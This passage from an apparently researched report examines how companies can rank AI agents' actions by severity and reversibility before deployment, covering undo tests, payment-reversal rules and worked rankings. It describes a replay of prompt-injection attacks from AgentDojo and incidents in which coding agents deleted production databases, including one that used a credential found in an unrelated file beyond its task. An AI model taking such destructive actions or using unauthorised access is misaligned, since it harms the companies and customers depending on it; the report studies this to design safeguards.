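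Sufi reviewed the draft labels for 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the labels in only 75 cases (51%), and were higher in 67 and lower in six. Agreement was good at the extremes, with matches for 28 of the 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of the 34 labelled R4. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 matched, and Sufi rated the other 30 as harder to recover.

The 51% doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi co-wrote the study and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which exaggerates the disagreement across the catalogue. The R1 result is still worrying, because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would carry out the recovery. A company would have to settle those questions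 for its own systems before relying on an R1 label.

### Undoing a change can destroy later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo procedures work after someone else has made a further change. They used text files, Git (software that keeps successive versions of a project's files) and SQLite (a small database).

| | Agent's change | Someone's later change | Simple undo | Undo that first checks for later changes |
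|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text file | Edits one paragraph | Edits another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Git | Saves a version | Saves another version | Removes the later version from the top of the project's history and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stays on disk | Stops and keeps the later version |
| SQLite | Creates a table | Adds a row to it | Deletes the table and the new row | Stops and keeps the row |

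The SQLite result shows a problem with defining recovery as a return to the starting state. After the undo, the database's tables and rows matched those from before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would have recorded a success even though a colleague's row was gone. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking after an undo both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

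More selective methods can sometimes do both. One is a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's edit. This worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped, and a person would have had to decide. In SQLite, the researchers wrote an undo command that changed a row back only if nobody had altered it since. Gray suggested recording the size of a change instead of the old value. If an agent adds $100 to a budget by mistake and a manager then adds $50, subtracting $100 leaves the manager's change intact. This works for sums but not for values such as a customer's address.

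Other tests showed that the same operation can be reversible in one setting and not in another. Undoing a saved version in Git normally restored everything the researchers measured, but if a merge was in progress, it lost the markers that recorded the merge. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. An agent that fills in web forms could therefore lose someone's work just by closing a tab.

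These were small tests of cases the researchers chose because they expected trouble, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The changes also happened one after another, so the study didn't test what happens when someone changes a record between the check and the undo, which could happen in a busy system.

### A replay of recorded attacks

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the actions that their software would have paused for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service work, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

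The software would have paused all 29 attack actions, while a simple rule of asking before every write would have paused 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

However, all 11 extra cases depended on one rule. Once an agent has read any data, the software treats a later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers applied this rule to web page requests because a request can carry stolen data in the address. When they counted web requests as ordinary reads instead, the software paused 18 of the 29 attack actions, the same number as the simple rule, and made 1,891 requests for approval. The gain in this test therefore came from watching for leaks, and grading writes by how easily someone could undo them added almost nothing.

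The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 actions, or what the agents would have done next. The software didn't reduce the number of approval requests, which matters because human approvers tire (see the section on stages). Waghmare and Sufi don't claim to have shown that their labels are accurate across the catalogue, that recovery is generally reliable or that the system reduces harm. Showing that it reduces harm would take a trial in live use.

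### The share of an agent's tools that are reversible

Zhai and colleagues propose a number for the whole task. The reversibility ratio is the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact inverse) ÷ all tools

If six of an agent's twelve tools only read data and three others have exact inverses, the share of its tools that count as reversible is 9/12, or 0.75. A company can calculate this share before the agent runs and use it to compare two sets of tools for the same job.

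Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n that nobody can undo for free. If the ratio ρ is 0.75, that would be at least five actions in a run of twenty. But this follows only if the agent uses every tool equally often. An invoice agent might instead read nineteen records and make one payment. The ratio also doesn't account for severity, so a tool that sends a newsletter counts the same as one that wipes a database.

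Once an agent has sent an email or settled a payment, a more capable model can't take it back. A company can reduce the harm from irreversible actions only by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or by moving those actions to the end of the task. In 1981, Gray similarly recommended holding back any action that a system couldn't undo until the rest of the transaction had succeeded. An invoice agent, for example, would do all the matching and checking before releasing the payment.

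Zhai and colleagues ran 1,008 trials with simulated tools in which the user changed the request partway through. One method undid the agent's work only as far back as the first action that conflicted with the new request. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting again from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded an average of 11.41. This is good evidence for undoing only what is necessary, but the tools were already labelled with their reversibility classes. In a real company, someone would have to classify the tools first.

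### Scoring an action by its weakest undo step

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to decide automatically whether an action is reversible enough to allow. First, a person describes every tool that can change something, using five types of relation:

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
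| Compensation | Another tool offsets the effect at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something the company can't replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The effect reaches someone or something outside | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the description, up to a maximum of 1, and the loss is a fraction that represents the cost of compensating. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR works backwards to find a series of steps that would undo it. The whole series gets the score of its weakest step:

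score = minimum of the step scores

POLAR blocks the change if it finds no complete series or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an agent proposes to mark a purchase order as urgent and then place it. Another tool can remove the mark exactly, so that step scores 1. The supplier accepts returns for a 10% fee, and the person who described the tool set w at 0.95, so placing the order scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The lowest step score is therefore 0.855, and POLAR allows the change. With a 20% return fee, placing the order would score 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and POLAR would block the change. If the agent also wanted to email the supplier, the overall score would be 0 regardless of the fee.

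Using the weakest step prevents several easy steps from hiding an impossible one, but it ignores costs that add up. Ten such orders would still score 0.855, although undoing them would mean paying ten return fees. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose among undo plans that have already passed. The score also combines the size of the loss with confidence in the undo, so 0.80 could mean a certain loss of 20% or a free undo that the person is only 80% confident about. A 10% fee gets the same score on a $50 order as on a $5 million one, so POLAR can't replace a severity rating.

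Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without POLAR, and measured the average reward, which scores whether the task was completed correctly. POLAR improved the reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks it helped the four weaker models, for example raising Qwen3-8B's reward from 0.351 to 0.462. But it lowered the reward for the two strongest models in five of their six combinations, including a fall from 0.455 to 0.213 for GPT-OSS-120B on retail tasks. All six models are far behind the best current ones, and the results give little reason to expect that POLAR would help a stronger agent complete its work.

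Even the gains on airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, a version of POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it improved the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak model makes many wrong changes, so it might score better simply by making fewer.

The retail results suggest why POLAR can do harm. The changes it blocked most often there included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which POLAR scores 0 because they have an external side effect. Customers often have good reason to ask for these, so an action can be hard to undo and still be what the company should do.

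Reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. A model could lose reward because POLAR stopped a legitimate return, or avoid a disaster without gaining reward. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the study can't show how many were worth blocking.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent posts a customer's account details in a chat channel that the company shares with a supplier, and deletes the post ten minutes later. The channel looks the same as before, but if anyone at the supplier read the post, the action fails the third requirement for restoration. The company has to classify the action as though someone will read the post, because the agent can't predict whether anyone will.

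The case is less clear if only colleagues read the message, since Waghmare and Sufi's requirement concerns outside parties. Korth and colleagues' approach is more useful here because it follows what people did with the information. If a colleague in finance issued a credit because of the message, deleting the message leaves the credit in place, and someone has to reverse it separately. A button labelled "undo" can make this easy to miss. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, previews what an undo will restore and marks the effects that will remain.

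Suppose an agent deletes a folder that contains its own complete backup. Before the deletion, the action appears to meet the first requirement because a full record of the prior state exists, but the deletion removes both copies. The deletion at PocketOS, described in a later section, involved this kind of problem.

The record therefore has to survive the action. Gray advised keeping undo records on several devices that fail independently. With agents, the backup also needs separate permissions, because an agent whose credential can delete both copies might do so even if they are on different continents. A company can check this by asking whether any copy would survive if the agent used every permission it has. If none would, the deletion is irreversible, however many backups there are.

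A reversible action can become irreversible before anyone notices the mistake. A recovery window is the time within which someone can still undo or compensate for an action. Suppose deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. An agent deletes the wrong file on July 1, and the finance team finds out on August 5, when it finishes checking July's accounts. The file could be restored until July 31, so the deletion is irreversible by the time the team discovers it.

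The window is useful for ranking only when compared with how long it takes to discover mistakes. If 70% of wrong deletions are found and repaired within 30 days, the other 30% are irreversible in practice, and the company should count them that way. It can reduce that share by keeping deleted files longer or checking more often. A weekly check would have caught the July deletion about three weeks before the window closed.

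Compensation also gets harder with time, because other people and agents build on the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If someone later finds that a supplier's bank details were wrong, the company can list every payment that relied on them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any way to roll back a change.

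## Combining severity and reversibility into a ranking

After a company rates changes for severity and reversibility, it still has to rank them by how soon an agent may make them.

### Ranking actions, then systems

The items to rank are pairs of a system and an action, such as posting a ledger entry or deleting one. The system takes the rank of the worst action that the agent's credential permits there. Suppose an agent's job is to add notes to supplier records, but its account can also edit bank details. For that agent, the supplier system takes the rank of editing bank details, even if the agent has never edited any.

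An agent's assigned task is a poor guide to the harm it could do, because mistakes and attacks can lead it to act outside that task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an incident in which a reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring agents' risk, also counts the tools registered to an agent, whether or not the agent uses them. But it gives each tool a severity weight and adds the weights, up to a maximum. If a mild tool had a weight of 1 and a dangerous one a weight of 10, ten tools for saving drafts would score the same as one that could empty a bank account. Ranking by the worst possible action avoids this. Liu and colleagues similarly give a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member. The drawback is that an agent with one dangerous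 permission ranks the same as an agent with twenty, but that matters little for deciding what to open first, since both have to wait.

Ranking by the worst permitted action also lets the company easily speed up deployment by removing permissions an agent doesn't need. If the note-taking agent can no longer edit bank details, it moves from the end of the queue to near the front.

A narrow version of an action can be ranked earlier than the full action if software outside the agent enforces the limit. Waghmare and Sufi recommend defining exactly what the narrow version may contain, because checking for dangerous words isn't enough. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the standard command for reading, may still call a function that changes data. A company could therefore give an early rank to five saved queries that an engineer has checked, but not to every query that lacks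 the word DELETE.

### What a company can undo in finance

Network rules and the law largely determine whether a payment can be reversed. The rules described here are American, and payment networks elsewhere set their own.

US companies pay many suppliers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that moves payments between banks in batches. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, requires a reversal to reach the receiving bank within five banking days after the original payment settles (*Reversals and Enforcement*). The sender may reverse a payment only for specific errors, mainly a duplicate, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount or certain wrong dates. The reversal must be for the original amount, so a company that paid $5,000 instead of $500 has to request the full $5,000 back and send a separate payment of $500.

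These reasons don't cover every mistake an agent can make. If the agent in OpenAI's example had renewed the document-signing subscription, it would have paid the right vendor the right amount, so the company would have no grounds for a reversal and would have to ask the vendor for a refund.

Even a permitted reversal can fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank doesn't have to process it and may return it if the account doesn't hold enough money. The sending bank can also ask for a payment back for any reason, under a change described in Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024). The receiving bank must answer within ten banking days, but it can refuse.

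Wire transfers are harder to undo. The Federal Reserve (2025) describes settlement on Fedwire, its service for large payments, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". The average Fedwire payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, but the median was about $18,000, which means many are no larger than an ordinary supplier's invoice.

Commercial law allows payment orders to be cancelled in limited circumstances. Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a section of the state's commercial code, a sender can cancel an order if the bank is notified in time to act before accepting it. After that, the bank must agree to the cancellation or a rule of the transfer system must allow it. Once the recipient's own bank has accepted the order, the payment must also have been unauthorised, a duplicate, too large, or meant for someone who wasn't entitled to it. Even then, the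 bank can recover the money from the recipient only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the sender must cover the bank's losses and legal fees, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Instant payments leave even less time to react. *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022), the federal regulation covering the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, requires the recipient's bank to credit the recipient immediately after accepting a payment. The bank may first ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money, but a stranger's account may give it no such cause. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers that they may never recover money sent to a wrong account number.

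These rules make a supplier's bank details one of the most dangerous fields in the company. The Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J* explains that a recipient's bank may pay a wire by account number even if the order names someone else, unless the bank knows about the mismatch. A sender who had no notice of this practice may not have to pay, but otherwise the supplier's correct name offers little protection against a wrong account number.

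In the earlier example of six monthly payments to a stranger's account, the ACH reversal deadline would have passed for at least five of them, or $200,000. Money misdirected by a change of bank details can therefore be recovered only for a short time after each payment goes out.

Accountants correct a posted ledger entry by adding another that cancels it. If an agent records a $900 software bill as travel, a clerk posts a second entry that takes $900 off travel, then a third that records the bill as software. The balances are now right, and all three entries stay in the books. This is compensation (R2 in Waghmare and Sufi's classes), and it takes a clerk a few minutes. Permission to delete posted entries should rank much later than permission to post them, because a deletion can remove the evidence of the mistake.

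Errors are harder to correct once accountants close the month, because the accounting system then normally rejects entries dated in that month. If someone finds the $900 error after July has closed, a clerk can correct it in August, which leaves both months slightly wrong, or a senior accountant can reopen July. If the company has already published accounts or filed a tax return that includes July, a large error may mean correcting those documents too. Staff might have a month before the close to correct an entry posted on July 3, but only hours to correct one posted the evening before the close.

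### A worked ranking

The following ranking is an illustration for a fictional wholesaler. It uses four levels of severity:

- S1: less than $1,000
- S2: $1,000 to $10,000
- S3: $10,000 to $100,000
- S4: more than $100,000

For harm that isn't financial, such as a leak, managers choose the level of the financial loss they would consider equally bad. The reversibility classes run from R1 (restorable) through R2 (compensable) and R3 (hard to recover) to R4 (irreversible). A matrix then converts each combination into a rank, where the company opens rank 1 first and rank 5 last:

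| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| S2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| S4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The wholesaler's bank limits the agent's payments to $50,000 a day, its ledger limits the agent's entries to $10,000 each, and a wrong bank account could go unnoticed for six months.

| System and action | Severity | Class | Recovery window | Who can undo it | Rank |
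|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: save a draft | S1 | R1 | 90 days of version history | The agent | 1 |
| Support desk: change a ticket's status, with customer notices off | S1 | R1 | Until someone acts on the status | The agent | 1 |
| Ledger: post an entry early in the month | S2 | R2 | Until the month closes | Anyone who can post entries | 2 |
| Ledger: post an entry just before the close | S2 | R3 | A few hours | A senior accountant | 3 |
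| Email: send a fixed template to the customer on a ticket | S1 | R4 | None | Nobody | 3 |
| Payments: release an ACH payment | S3 | R3 | Five banking days after settlement, for permitted reasons | The banks, if the money is still there | 4 |
| Payments: release a wire or instant payment | S3 | R4 | None once the recipient's bank accepts | Nobody, without a bank's or the recipient's consent | 5 |
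| Supplier records: change bank details | S4 | R3 | Until the next payment run | A clerk before the run, the banks afterwards | 5 |
| Email: send any text or file to any address | S4 | R4 | None | Nobody | 5 |
| Access system: make someone an administrator | S4 | R3 | Until that person uses the access | A security administrator | 5 |
| Production database: delete rows, with access to the backups too | S4 | R4 | None | Nobody | 5 |

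Some of these ratings are debatable. The table lists a wire as R4 because the company can't count on a bank agreeing to cancel it, but it could count as R3 because a bank might agree. The change of bank details gets the class that applies after the money has gone, because the wholesaler may not notice the change for months. It would be R1 if somebody always checked it before the next payment run.

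The table also shows how much a company can gain by narrowing a permission. An agent that can email any text or file to any address is in the last group, but one that can only send a fixed template to the customer on a ticket has rank 3. If the ledger's software stopped the agent from posting in the three days before a close, the ledger as a whole would move from rank 3 to rank 2.

Some organisations use a simple list instead. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, the university's guide to classifying AI agents, recommends human approval for external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to systems of record. That would cover nearly everything in the table except the draft note. The list is a sensible starting point because anyone can apply it quickly. But it requires the same approval for a routine ledger entry as for adding an administrator,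 so it can't help a company decide which approval to drop first.

### Three ways to combine the ratings

The matrix is one way to combine the ratings. A company can use it before any agent has run, because it doesn't need an error rate, and everyone can see why an action got its rank. However, the ranks in the cells are judgements. If the wholesaler changed the rank for S1 and R4 from 3 to 2, templated emails would open to agents at the same stage as ledger entries. The matrix also doesn't order the five actions at rank 5, which range from a $50,000 payment to the loss of the whole database.

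Another method is to rank actions by reversibility class first and use severity only to break ties. This protects the company if it underestimates severity, since it won't open an irreversible action to agents early just because someone thought the action harmless. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, also give a mathematical argument for treating irreversible harm separately. They adapt the formula banks use for credit losses, defining an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times the blast radius, and prove that detection and reversal can't substitute for preventing irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which nearly guarantees the conclusion. That assumption is fair if review means a report someone reads the next morning, but not if the payment system requires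 approval before it releases the money.

Sorting the table strictly by reversibility puts some of the most harmful actions ahead of trivial ones. Making someone an administrator is R3 and sending a templated email is R4, so the agent would be allowed to appoint administrators before it could email a customer that a ticket was closed.

The third method estimates the money the company expects to lose before it notices a problem:

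expected loss = error rate × actions before detection × loss per error × unrecovered share

The unrecovered share is the part of the loss that the company never gets back. Unlike the other methods, this formula includes volume, and its results are in money, so managers can compare them with what the agent saves. But it needs an error rate, and a company can get a reliable one only from trials.

### Two cases that reverse the order

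In the first of two illustrative cases, an agent assigns expense categories to 5,000 ledger entries a day and gets 1% of them wrong. The company notices after ten days, and each wrong entry costs 12 euros of staff time to correct. None of that time comes back, so the unrecovered share is 1:

0.01 × 50,000 × €12 × 1 = €6,000

In the other case, an agent sends 20 transfers a day of 40,000 euros each, and 0.1% go to the wrong account. The company again notices after ten days, and on average recovers half of the money:

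0.001 × 200 × €40,000 × 0.5 = €4,000

For the other two methods, a wrong category does less than €1,000 of harm and can be corrected with a counter-entry, so it is rated S1 and R2. These ratings are less severe than those in the table because this agent can choose only a category. A misdirected transfer is rated S3, with the severity levels read in euros, and R3 because recovery depends on the banks.

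| Method | Miscoded entries | Misdirected transfers | Opens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Entries |
| Reversibility first | R2 | R3 | Entries |
| Expected loss | €6,000 | €4,000 | Transfers |

Expected loss puts the transfers first, which most finance directors would find alarming. The two averages come from very different distributions. If errors are independent, the miscoding will almost always cost between €5,400 and €6,600. With the transfers, there is an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong in the ten days and an 18% chance that at least one payment of €40,000 is lost. A large company might reasonably accept that risk, since it takes many similar risks and its losses average out, but a single lost transfer could leave a small company unable to make payroll.

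The order also depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If the error rate for transfers were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would be €6,000, the same as for the entries. The company would need many thousands of transfers to tell those rates apart, but this agent makes only 200 in ten working days.

The unrecovered share is similarly uncertain. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives default weights for irreversibility, including 0.20 for a database insert that someone can roll back, 0.80 for an external email, 0.90 for a committed financial transaction and 1.00 for a permanent deletion. If the unrecovered share is 0.90 instead of the assumed half, the expected loss from the transfers rises to €7,200 and the ranking reverses. A company should replace these defaults with its own figures, since they are not measurements of how much money companies recover.

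It therefore seems best to set the order with the matrix and use expected loss to check volume. Before opening an action, the company would set a maximum for any single loss and a budget for the expected loss. If it can't tolerate losing €40,000 at once, the transfers have to wait, however low their average cost. The entries can open early, but €6,000 every ten days may be more than the work is worth.

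If the company checked every two days, the expected loss before detection would fall from €6,000 to €1,200 for the entries and from €4,000 to €800 for the transfers. The figure for the transfers assumes the same recovery rate, but that would probably improve too, because an ACH payment, for example, can still be reversed after two days but not after ten working days.

### Access and autonomy

One objection to any single ranking is that it confuses what an agent can change with how independently it works. Huang (2025) makes this criticism of an Amazon Web Services framework in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The framework has four levels, from agents that only read data when a person asks to agents that start work themselves and act without approval. Huang points out that such a scale has no clear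 place for an agent that reads everything all day without supervision, or for one that can write but needs approval every time.

Huang instead proposes scoring an agent on two scales. The agent scores 1 for reading, 2 for writing and 3 for both, and from 1 to 3 for autonomy. Its risk is the product of the two scores.

The two scales are an improvement, but multiplying them can put agents in the wrong order. One of Huang's examples is a fraud detection agent that monitors millions of transactions a day by itself but can only flag them for review. It scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can write, but only with approval for each action, scores 2 × 1 = 2. Huang argues that the fraud agent is inherently less risky, yet it gets the higher score. The access scale is also too coarse to rank write actions, since saving a draft and wiping a database both count as writing.

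*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* avoids the problem by not combining the numbers. It gives each deployment an autonomy tier and records reversibility and data sensitivity separately. In this scheme, more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk, because a fully autonomous agent with a tested way to stop safely may be safer than one that hands over to a person who isn't reliably available.

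A company should also keep an agent's autonomy out of the ranking, by ranking each action as though nobody will approve it and then deciding separately whether to require approval. Otherwise, adding an approval button would make a payment rank as safer, and the payment would keep that rank even after the approvers had stopped reading what they approved.

### Small errors in large numbers

Another objection is that the matrix rates one action at a time, so it lets an agent repeat a small, reversible error thousands of times. For example, in one task from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, agents had to reconcile a merchant's returned goods and credit the simulated customer. The correct credits already allowed for processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40, but the agents charged the fees again separately in 27 of 32 attempts. All four models made this error, and in 23 of those 27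 attempts the customer ended up $344.20 short.

A bank can correct a $344.20 shortfall with another credit, so the error is S1 and R2, which gives it rank 1. Three such errors total more than $1,000, and 30 total more than $10,000, which is S3. Finding all the affected customers may cost more than the credits.

Whether an error repeats matters as much as the amount involved. An agent that misunderstands how fees work will make the same mistake in every similar case. If its errors were independent, those in opposite directions might partly cancel out, and a spot check of a few cases would give a fair idea of the rest. Using several agents may not help if they all run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee show in a mathematical model that some risk from a shared flaw remains however many agents a company adds, though the numbers in their examples are illustrative.

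The remedy is to rate severity by the largest total harm that could build up before anyone checks. In the miscoding case, 500 wrong entries cost €6,000, so the entries become S2 and move from rank 1 to rank 2. A daily limit on the agent's entries would move them back to rank 1 if the ledger enforced it.

### When to rank again

Ranks go out of date. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or context change, and Stanford requires new classifications as capabilities change and an annual review of high-risk systems. If a company knows which part of the ranking each change affects, it can redo only that part. A company that had to redo the whole ranking after every change would soon stop doing so.

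| What changes | What to work out again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or permission | The worst permitted action | An update lets a connector that only read supplier records edit them |
| Automation in a connected system | The reversibility class | Changing a ticket's status now emails the customer |
| Backups, retention or the time between checks | The recovery window | The notes system keeps versions for 7 days instead of 90 |
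| The volume of work | The total loss before detection | The agent takes over a second subsidiary's entries |
| The model or its instructions | The error rate and expected loss | The company moves the agent to a newer model |
| Payment or accounting rules | The class and the recovery window | A payment network changes its deadline for reversals |

The second row is the easiest to miss, because the agent itself has not changed. When the support team turns on customer notices, changing a ticket's status goes from R1 to R4 and from rank 1 to rank 3. The support team may not know that an agent uses the field. The ranking therefore needs an owner who is told about changes to connected systems as well as changes to the agent.

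A new model shouldn't normally change a system's severity or its reversibility class, since it has the same permissions as the old one. But it can invalidate an estimate that assumed the agent wouldn't try certain things, as happened with the Anthropic incident agent that Clinton describes.

Besides planned changes, triggers include incidents, near misses and failed attempts to restore a backup, each of which shows that at least one entry in the table was wrong. After a failed restoration, every action that relied on that backup should move to R4 until a restoration succeeds.

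Companies can see some changes coming years ahead. Fedwire runs 22 hours a day from Monday to Friday, except on holidays, and the Federal Reserve plans to add Sundays and weekday holidays in 2028 or 2029. An agent with permission to send wires could then make a final payment on a day when nobody in finance is working. A company that relies on same-day checks would have to staff those days or block the agent from paying on them.

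## When an agent reaches beyond its assigned system

The wholesaler ranked its systems on the assumption that each agent acts only in its assigned system, with the credential the company gave it. Suppose the agent that adds notes to supplier records runs on a server where a bookkeeper once saved a payment password in a script. Nobody gave the agent that password, but it can read the script and use the password to pay suppliers, even though the company ranked it as an agent that only adds notes.

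An agent's granted access is what it may use under the deployment plan. Its effective access is everything it can reach through its network connections, connected tools and credentials, including any credentials it could find while working. As with blast radius, only an enforced control, such as a narrower permission or a blocked network address, can reduce effective access.

An agent can get extra access without looking for it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a coding agent that worked in a folder whose settings file held the login for the company's production database. The agent picked up the login automatically, and a command that would have been harmless on a local test database wiped the production one.

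### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence:

1. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes.
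2. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single command to delete the volume. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
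5. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The details of the staging task come only from Crane.

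When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Models write such explanations after the fact, so this one may not reflect what led to the deletion, though Crane calls it a confession. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so an agent could have followed that rule and still wiped the database.

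The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of any booking made since that backup. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### What Railway recovered and changed

PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion command had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used, or how PocketOS combined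 the recovered data with the records it had rebuilt by hand.

PocketOS couldn't have counted on this recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it was possible. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same command and asked Railway for any snapshot it had (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't show whether anyone checked the disaster backups. When a company rates reversibility, it should count only recovery methods that it has tested or that its provider has promised.

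Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion, but its API didn't. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for the API. Railway also delayed deleting the backups and said it would make it more obvious what each token can access.

The change didn't cover every way to lose a volume. On May 7, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a production volume. According to the reply, the 48 hours applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if the customer had wiped it. In August 2026, Railway's documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described deletion through the API as permanent. A company can most safely learn its recovery window by deleting something unimportant and trying to restore it.

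Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access and couldn't be limited to a single environment. That seems wrong, because Railway's *Public API Reference* already described single-environment tokens in August 2025. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also complained that tokens weren't limited to particular operations, and Railway's account doesn't fully answer this. It mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that act for a user, so a narrower token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production volumes.

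### The entries a ranking would have got wrong

Crane doesn't mention ranking the agent's actions. If PocketOS had ranked the deletion of a staging volume, using the wholesaler's severity levels, it might reasonably have written the entries in the middle column:

| | Plausible entry before the incident | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| System | Staging | Staging and production |
| Severity | S1: someone has to recreate test data | S4: customers lose three months of bookings |
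| Reversibility class | R1: restore the volume's backup | R4 without Railway's help, R3 with it |
| Recovery window | 48 hours, as in the dashboard | None through the API |
| Who can undo it | PocketOS | Railway, if it has a usable copy |
| Rank | 1 | 5 |

The S4 rating is an estimate because Crane gives no figure for the loss. It assumes that permanently losing three months of bookings would have cost more than $100,000. The recovery makes R3 a fair class in hindsight, but S4 actions are rank 5 in the matrix under both R3 and R4.

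The last section's rule was to rank a system by the worst action the agent's credential permits there. The rule has to cover every credential the agent can reach. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS if the company had considered only the credentials it meant the agent to use.

### Deletions with other causes

In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live system behind an online course platform, including 2.5 years of students' work. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had asked the agent to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure and lists what it manages in a "state file". During the cleanup, Grigorev gave the agent an archive from an old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that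 listed the live course platform. The agent then ran a command that deletes everything listed in the file.

The deletion also removed the automatic snapshots. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev accepts the blame. The agent had advised keeping a new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

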